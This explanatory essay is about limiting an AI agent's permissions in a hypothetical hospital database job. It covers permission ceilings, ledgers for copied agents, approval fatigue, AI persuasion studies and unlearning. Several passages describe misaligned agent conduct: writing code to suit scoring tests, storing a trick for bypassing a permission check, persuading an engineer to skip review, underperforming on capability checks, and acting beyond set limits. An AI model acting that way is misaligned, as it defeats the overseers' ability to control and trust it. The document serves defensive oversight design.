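The envelope determines whether a grant survives a change. Zhang and Zhang add a separate limit, the *ceiling*, on what the system may ever be permitted to do under that grant. The hospital fixes the ceiling *B* at the start. If the system later proposes a new set of permissions *P*′, the permissions in force become

*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*,

where ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. The system can always give up permissions. It can gain them, within the ceiling, only by meeting conditions that the hospital set in advance. Raising the ceiling takes a new grant from a person.

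The hospital's ceiling could consist of the 13 grants and the two permissions it held in reserve, to read the database's configuration and to add an index to the copy. If the system requested permission to add the index and access to the real patient records, it could get only the permission to add the index.

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the system can't take its effects beyond the ceiling. The argument is a chain:

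effects of an action ⊆ what the request covers ⊆ permissions in force ⊆ ceiling.

The proof assumes that the enforcement point checks every protected action, that the system can't alter the enforcement point, and that subagents' permissions also stay within a ceiling. It also assumes that a request covers everything the action does. The updated profiler violates this last assumption, because a request to run it doesn't mention sending timings to the manufacturer. To keep the timings from being sent, the hospital would have to block the profiler's network access.

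The ceiling matters most under *earned autonomy*, a popular policy in which an organisation gives an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Zhang and Zhang accept this below a fixed ceiling, but object if good performance can raise the ceiling. Agents often help to produce the evidence of their own reliability. The hospital's system can read the scoring tests and write code to suit them, so passing them shows little about whether it can safely be trusted with more. For security, the hospital has to assume that the system will eventually obtain everything that such evidence can unlock. An organisation that plans to remove the last limit after enough good months has therefore already given up its guarantee.

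A tighter guarantee has to depend on something the system can't produce itself, such as an outside audit, a person's signature or a calendar date. The hospital could let a passed test unlock the database's configuration but require the engineer's signature for the index.

The paper has no measurements, so it doesn't show how often grants go out of date or how often an envelope would interrupt harmless work. Choosing the ceiling is also still a matter of judgement, because a high one protects little and a low one stops useful work. Zhang and Zhang leave open how to limit several versions of a system running at once.

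### Four copies and 160 hours

The hospital's list lets the system start only limited subagents. But an engineer in a hurry might start four full copies of the system to try four repairs at once. If each copy keeps the original grant of 40 CPU-hours, together they can use 160 without any copy exceeding its own limit.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a ledger that divides a grant among copies instead of duplicating it. No copy can alter the ledger, and every protected action has to pass a check against it. The rule for a budget is

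hours already spent + hours held by all active copies ≤ hours originally granted.

If a system with a 40-hour limit has used 12 hours before it splits into four copies, the copies share the remaining 28, which could be 7 hours each. The ledger cuts off the original system in the same step, so it can't use any more hours. If a copy splits again, its own copies share what is left of its 7 hours.

Some permissions can't be divided among copies the way hours can. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, only one active copy at a time may hold a given permission, so only one of the four could write to the hospital's code branch. Their general model allows other limits on how many copies hold a permission.

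Copies can also combine permissions that are harmless on their own. If one copy may read sensitive data and another may send messages outside, together they can leak the data. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang define a permission as a complete action, including the data, the destination and the purpose, so cooperating copies can't combine parts of two permissions into an action that nobody approved.

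### Replacing, withdrawing and restoring

Suppose that on Tuesday someone finds real names among the invented patients, and the engineer withdraws the system's permission to query that database. On Wednesday the server fails, and a technician restores Monday's backup, which includes the file of grants and the meter for processor time. The system can query the database again. If it had used 30 hours of processor time by Wednesday and the restored meter reads 5, it can also use 25 hours more than its limit allows.

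Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a backup can restore the system's code but not its old permissions. Each version gets a new serial number when it starts running, even if its files are identical to an earlier version's. The restored system needs new approval and can receive only what remains on the ledger. The hospital could follow the same rule by keeping its grants, withdrawals and meter readings on a separate machine and never rolling them back.

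If software replaces a system by starting the new version and then stopping the old one, a crash between the two steps can leave both running with full permissions. The ledger prevents this by transferring the permissions in a single step, so exactly one version holds them at any time.

The ledger also records each version's ancestors, so withdrawing a grant withdraws it from every later version, much as it does for subagents in DelegateGuard. This includes a copy that was offline at the time, because the ledger checks its ancestry when the copy next makes a request. To continue after a withdrawal, the system needs a new grant that doesn't derive from the old one. A new version also can't approve itself, and a reviewer under the same control as whoever proposed the version doesn't count as independent.

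Zhu and Wang prove these properties under ten assumptions, including that every relevant action goes through the check and that nobody can rewrite the ledger. They compared their prototype with simplified versions of four other rules on 32 cases. A correct rule should allow 14 of the cases and refuse 18.

| Rule | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The grant lasts as long as the session | 14 |
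| Any change cancels the grant | 18 |
| Withdrawing a grant withdraws everything passed on from it | 23 |
| Each version stays under its own fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 |

The first rule allowed everything and the second refused everything. The fixed ceiling did well partly because 24 of the 32 cases involve a change to a single version. One of its three errors was the case where copies duplicate a budget. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simplified alternatives, so the perfect score shows that the ledger does what they designed it to do. In a separate test, they interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and it always left exactly one version active.

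They also connected the ledger to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of successful variants. They used its editing tool to make one scripted change, then started the changed copy. The ledger accepted the new version's request and refused the old one's. They didn't run the agent's full cycle of improvement, so nobody has yet tested the ledger on a long series of changes that an agent chose for itself. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends it commands, and it can't merge the grants of two versions.

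### Approving changes instead of preventing them

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar controls to systems designed to keep improving. The stated aim is "not to prevent self-improvement" but to keep important updates under enforceable limits. People would define which parts a system may change, test each update away from the running system, and have someone other than its proposer approve it. They would also record where each update came from and what builds on it.

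The hospital would need that last record if a bad note spread. Suppose the engineer copies a note that seems useful into the system's instructions on the second day, and learns on the third day that it is wrong. The harness deletes the notes folder when the job ends, but the advice stays in the instructions. Gong and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a coding agent stores a trick for bypassing a permission check as a reusable skill. Other skills and later models may build on it, so deleting the original may not remove the trick.

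Approving updates can make a system less safe if reviewers select for the wrong thing. In one example, a proposed update leads to harmful actions in 10 per cent of tests and another does so in 30 per cent. If the reviewers always choose the second, perhaps because it scores better on the task, the accepted risk is 10 percentage points above the average of the proposals. Reviewers can detect this only if they also keep and test the updates they reject.

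Testing updates one at a time can miss a dangerous combination, a problem Gong and colleagues consider open. In the hospital, giving the nightly job access to the shared folder and moving the instructions there could each have passed its own test. Their paper is a survey and a set of proposals, so it doesn't show how well the controls work together.

### Exceptions and approval rates

A list can also go out of date when people add permissions without removing old ones. Suppose the hospital reuses its 13 grants for a new job every month, and each job needs two extra permissions that nobody removes. After a year the list has 37 entries. Each addition made sense at the time, but the system now holds permissions for jobs that ended months ago.

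Coding agents make such additions easy with an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the button saves users from repeated questions but silently widens what the agent may do. In a study of 16 users of AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully.

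Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its prompts for permission to take a single action. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

In a test with dangerous commands, people caught the command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6 per cent, according to the website Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each command automatically, blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic was comparing ways to run its own product, and it used the results to support making the classifier the default for many users. But the decline in people's performance within a session is hard to explain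 except by fatigue or habit.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Tool makers should therefore be wary of widening an allowlist because of a long run of approvals.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge, even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt gave them too little information in 31. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

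Asking users better questions may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. *Options, Not Clicks* tested software that offers limited permissions, such as access to one project folder, and users chose them 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent may do. That work is another source of exceptions.

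### Signs of a failing list

The hospital can detect most of these problems if it records when the system last used each grant, when the grant ends, and which version of the system the grant was approved for.

| Sign | Example | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used a grant for a long time | Permission to add an index, left over from March | Remove it |
| A temporary grant has no end date | Read access to the whole server, given one evening to fix an error | Set a date or remove it |
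| The system has changed since the approval | The supplier has replaced the model twice | Test the current version and approve it again |

Grants with a fixed end date can outlast the job they were made for. If the system finishes on the second day of a three-day grant, it still has access for another day. The harness should therefore end the grants when the job ends and keep the three-day limit as a backstop.

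Software can remove unused grants automatically, for example after a set number of steps. Zhang and Zhang recommend this because a system that keeps every permission it has ever justified will gradually reach its ceiling and stay there. Automatic removal reduces accidents but doesn't lower the ceiling, and a system that justified a permission once can usually justify it again. If the hospital never wants the system to have the index permission again, the engineer also has to remove it from the ceiling.

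## What a list of permissions does not limit

Even if the hospital's 13 grants fit the job, the enforcement point checks every request, and no forgotten program gives the system extra access, the list limits only which actions the system can take. What the system achieves with those actions depends on its ability. A chess grandmaster beats a beginner even though both are allowed the same moves.

A more capable system can do more with several of the hospital's grants. A weak system with permission to read the repository finds the slow query, while a more capable one may also notice a security hole in the live appointment program. With permission to write code, a weak system makes clumsy mistakes that the engineer catches, but a more capable one could write a flaw that she would miss. The enforcement point applies the same rules to both systems because none of the grants depends on ability.

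### One report to an engineer

Grant 8 lets the system send one report to the hospital's engineer. The risk depends on how persuasive the system is, even though this looks like the most harmless entry on the list. A weak system might write that the booking query no longer searches the whole table and now takes 1.8 seconds, and the engineer would then read the code, run the tests and decide whether to merge. A very persuasive system could use its one report to convince her that the change is urgent and that reading every line would waste her afternoon.

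Her decision matters because the hospital relies on her to read the code properly before it goes near the real patient records.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current AI systems are, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. The preprint, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first appeared in June 2026.

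In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

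In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions 13.9 points further than the neutral conversations did. The debaters moved opinions less than the AI did, even after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
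|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

In the third experiment, the canvassers finished 5.9 points behind the AI. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had collected money for over seven years. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

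Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

The hospital therefore has a reason to cap the length of each report as well as the number of reports. A cap would be only a limited help, because the AI that wrote 55 words at a time still did as well as the coached debaters. A fixed form with spaces for the files changed, the old response time and the new one would leave less room for persuasion. But the engineer would still read the comments in the code, which the system may write at any length.

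The experiments resemble the hospital's situation only loosely. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed politics with strangers, typically over six turns. One report is a single turn, and the engineer can check its claims by running the program. But if the harness also lets the system send her a question each time the enforcement point refuses a request, the exchange starts to look like a conversation.

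The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This would do little to protect the hospital, because the system would only have to persuade the engineer for as long as it takes to merge the code.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI may have no way to contact the people it is supposed to persuade. The hospital's list limits this kind of reach. However persuasive the system is, it can write to one engineer but not to the other staff or to patients.

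### Why nobody can list abilities

It would be hard to write grants that let a system use its skill with databases but not its skill at persuasion. Yudkowsky warned that a general system has no separate module for each subject, and such a system derives its particular skills from more general ones. For example, the engineer wants a clear report with many relevant, checkable claims, and in the persuasion experiments the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

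Researchers have tried to remove abilities from trained models, a process called *unlearning*. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual side effect, "concept bleeding". Dangerous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and ways of reasoning, so changes that suppress the dangerous ones spread through the shared weights and make the model worse at ordinary science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may rebuild a lost ability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept.

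Keeping a model from learning something works better than removing it afterwards. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained small language models on text from which they had filtered medical content, often only a few words at a time. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

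Some abilities can be separated. A model can lose most of its medicine and keep its biology, because medicine is a body of knowledge and a classifier can recognise much of the text that contains it. Persuasion is harder to remove because it appears in news stories, novels, advertisements and office email. A filter that removed it would probably also remove much of what a model needs to learn to write.

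Filtering is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that removed over 8 per cent of a model's training data. It caught 98 per cent of its target material, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was on target.

A developer who limits what a model knows also has to limit what it may read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' general performance did not suffer, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the conversation, for instance through a search tool.

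The hospital can't retrain the model it buys, so its main control over the model's abilities is which model it chooses. It could choose a weaker one that is still good enough to fix a slow query, but that would limit every skill at once, including the ones the job needs.

### An allowlist of subjects

Some alignment researchers wanted to apply the allowlist to an AI's thinking instead of its actions. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model other minds only in ways its designers approved. It could understand machines and materials extremely well, but would understand people too crudely to manipulate its programmers. The restriction should also make self-improvement somewhat harder, since the AI would understand less about its own mind.

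Designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human or something that people had partly shaped. Almost everything in the hospital's job involves one or the other. People wrote the slow code, patients' habits determine when the program is busy, and the AI needs some idea of what the engineer already knows to write a useful report. If people approved each new subject themselves, they would have to keep up with an AI that might try to open one every second.

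Christiano, commenting on Arbital, thought the idea too improbable to work on until researchers had run out of urgent problems. He doubted that anyone would give up that much effectiveness for safety, or that doing so would make the problem much easier. He argued that an AI that is under control only until it starts thinking about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble in some other way.

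A related idea is to train a second network to detect knowledge outside the task in the first network's internal workings, then train the first network to erase that knowledge. If the designers list the forbidden knowledge, this becomes another denylist. An allowlist version would erase everything except knowledge relevant to the task. That version is still a sketch, and the designers would have to define the task with example data, which could easily cover too much or too little.

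### Drexler's minimal learner

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned. MDL stands for *minimum description length*, the length of the shortest description of something. His proposal assumes that AI systems can already rewrite other AI systems to make them better, and he writes this as an operation:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI

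The base AI rewrites the object AI to do well on a chosen measure. If the measure is intelligence, the result is a smarter system. Drexler would instead ask for the *smallest* system that can still learn whatever its teachers give it. That system would drop its vocabulary, its knowledge of history and any detailed plans for the outside world, because these take up space and learning does not require them. He cites infants as evidence that this is possible, since they start out knowing no words and can grow up to be professors.

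Developers would then teach separate copies one subject each and record everything they taught. They could shrink each copy again so that it could no longer learn, and start every job from the same saved state so that nothing accumulated between jobs. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one part talks to the user, and separate parts generate and test designs without needing human language.

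The hospital could borrow some of this. A component that sees only queries and timings, and can't write persuasive text, could rewrite the slow code, and ordinary software could fill in the report. The hospital already deletes the notes and scripts so that each job starts fresh.

Today's language models learn to reason from the same text that teaches them about people, so developers don't have an "empty" learner to teach. Drexler admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world. He concluded that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" on their own, because several safe specialists could together form a system with broad, effectively unconstrained powers.

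Drexler's plan would also conflict with a ban on recursive self-improvement, because its first step is recursive improvement in measured, repeatable stages. He wanted to use that process to make a system that contained less information.

### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sets out Yudkowsky's three ways of getting good behaviour from a powerful AI. Its main example is an AI that suddenly gets access to the internet.

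| Approach | What it means | What happens with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI wants to do the right thing in that area | It uses the internet well |
| Limiting | The AI does not think or act in areas where nobody has made it safe | It leaves the internet alone until its programmers approve it |
| Opposing | People stop the AI from succeeding at something harmful that it would otherwise do | They cut the connection and shield the hardware so that it can't send radio signals |

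An allowlist limits a system that follows it willingly. If the system tries to get around the list and the enforcement point has to stop it, the list is a form of opposition, which Yudkowsky treats as a fallback.

A system that follows its list of permissions and one that is only blocked from going beyond it can look the same for months, until enforcement fails. Suppose a technician accidentally gives the task system access to the patient records on the second evening. The first kind of system leaves the records alone because no grant mentions them, while the second reads them if they would help.

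The hospital can aim for both by putting the list in the system's instructions and checking it at the enforcement point. The log of refused requests then becomes more useful. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* argues that if an AI searches for a way around a security measure, the design has a bug, even if everyone expects the search to fail. By that standard, the engineer should investigate a refused attempt to open the patient records even though the refusal worked. A polite question about the database's configuration is different, because the system is requesting access and not looking for a way around the rule.

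### Imagining the barriers gone

In the omnipotence test, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If it would then do something terrible, they should treat that as a fault now, even if the AI is nowhere near that powerful. Arbital compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment were due for a century.

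In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky advises designers to think at first as if there were no outside barriers, so that barriers don't distract them from building an AI that does not want to do harm. They can add barriers afterwards in case they failed to build one. The reasoning is that nobody can be very confident about what an advanced AI can't find out or do, so safety should not rest on such guesses.

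To apply the test, the hospital would imagine the system with unrestricted access instead of its 13 grants, and ask whether it would still stop at 2 seconds and leave the patient records alone. Nobody at the hospital can answer with confidence, and the model's supplier may not be able to either.

A security engineer would reply that this is why the controls belong outside the model. A lock on a file works the same way whether the program trying to open it is hostile, confused or following instructions that someone planted in a comment. The engineer can inspect the lock but not the model's motives. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* notes that computer security has always had to defend against intelligent adversaries who look for any flaw. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted outside the limits their developers had set.

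Yudkowsky also wants barriers, and the security engineer would also prefer a well-meaning system. They disagree about how far the barriers can be relied on, which depends on how able the system is compared with the people who built the barriers. Relying on barriers seems reasonable for a booking program, a known model and a 40-hour budget, but much less so for a system that could find a path through the hospital's network that the engineer had missed.

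The security engineer's reply is also weakest where a control relies on a person. A file lock works regardless of the system's motives, but the decision to merge the code may depend on them if the system can write a report that persuades the engineer to skip her review. The hospital can make her less dependent on the report by requiring her to run the hidden tests and compare the changed code with the original before she opens the report.

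### What a ban adds

A ban on self-improvement is the only rule the hospital has considered that directly addresses growth in the system's ability, which no grant mentions. If the system became much more capable on the second day, the list would stay the same, but the system could do more with most of its entries, including the report, the permission to write code and every hour of processor time.

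A ban on self-improvement is less useful against abilities the system had from the start. The AI persuaders in the experiments included ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to use plenty of information in their arguments. They did not have to improve themselves to beat the debaters, so a ban would not have affected them.

A ban would also have to apply in many places. Yudkowsky observed that greater effectiveness is useful for almost any goal, so the pressure towards it would have to be averted "all over the place". Just as people who can't edit their brains can build calculators, a system that can't change its weights can still find other ways to work better.

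One proposal in the omnipotence test deals with growth more directly than a list of permissions does. The AI would detect any new ability that nobody had checked, and pause until a programmer approved its use. Arbital recommends this over having programmers watch for sudden gains and press a pause button, because a gain might come faster than they could react.

The hospital could do a rough version of this from outside. The harness could give the system the same harmless exercises each evening, such as finding planted faults in a sample program, and suspend the job if its score rose sharply above its first-day score. The comparison would cover only the skills somebody thought to test, and a system that did badly on purpose would pass.
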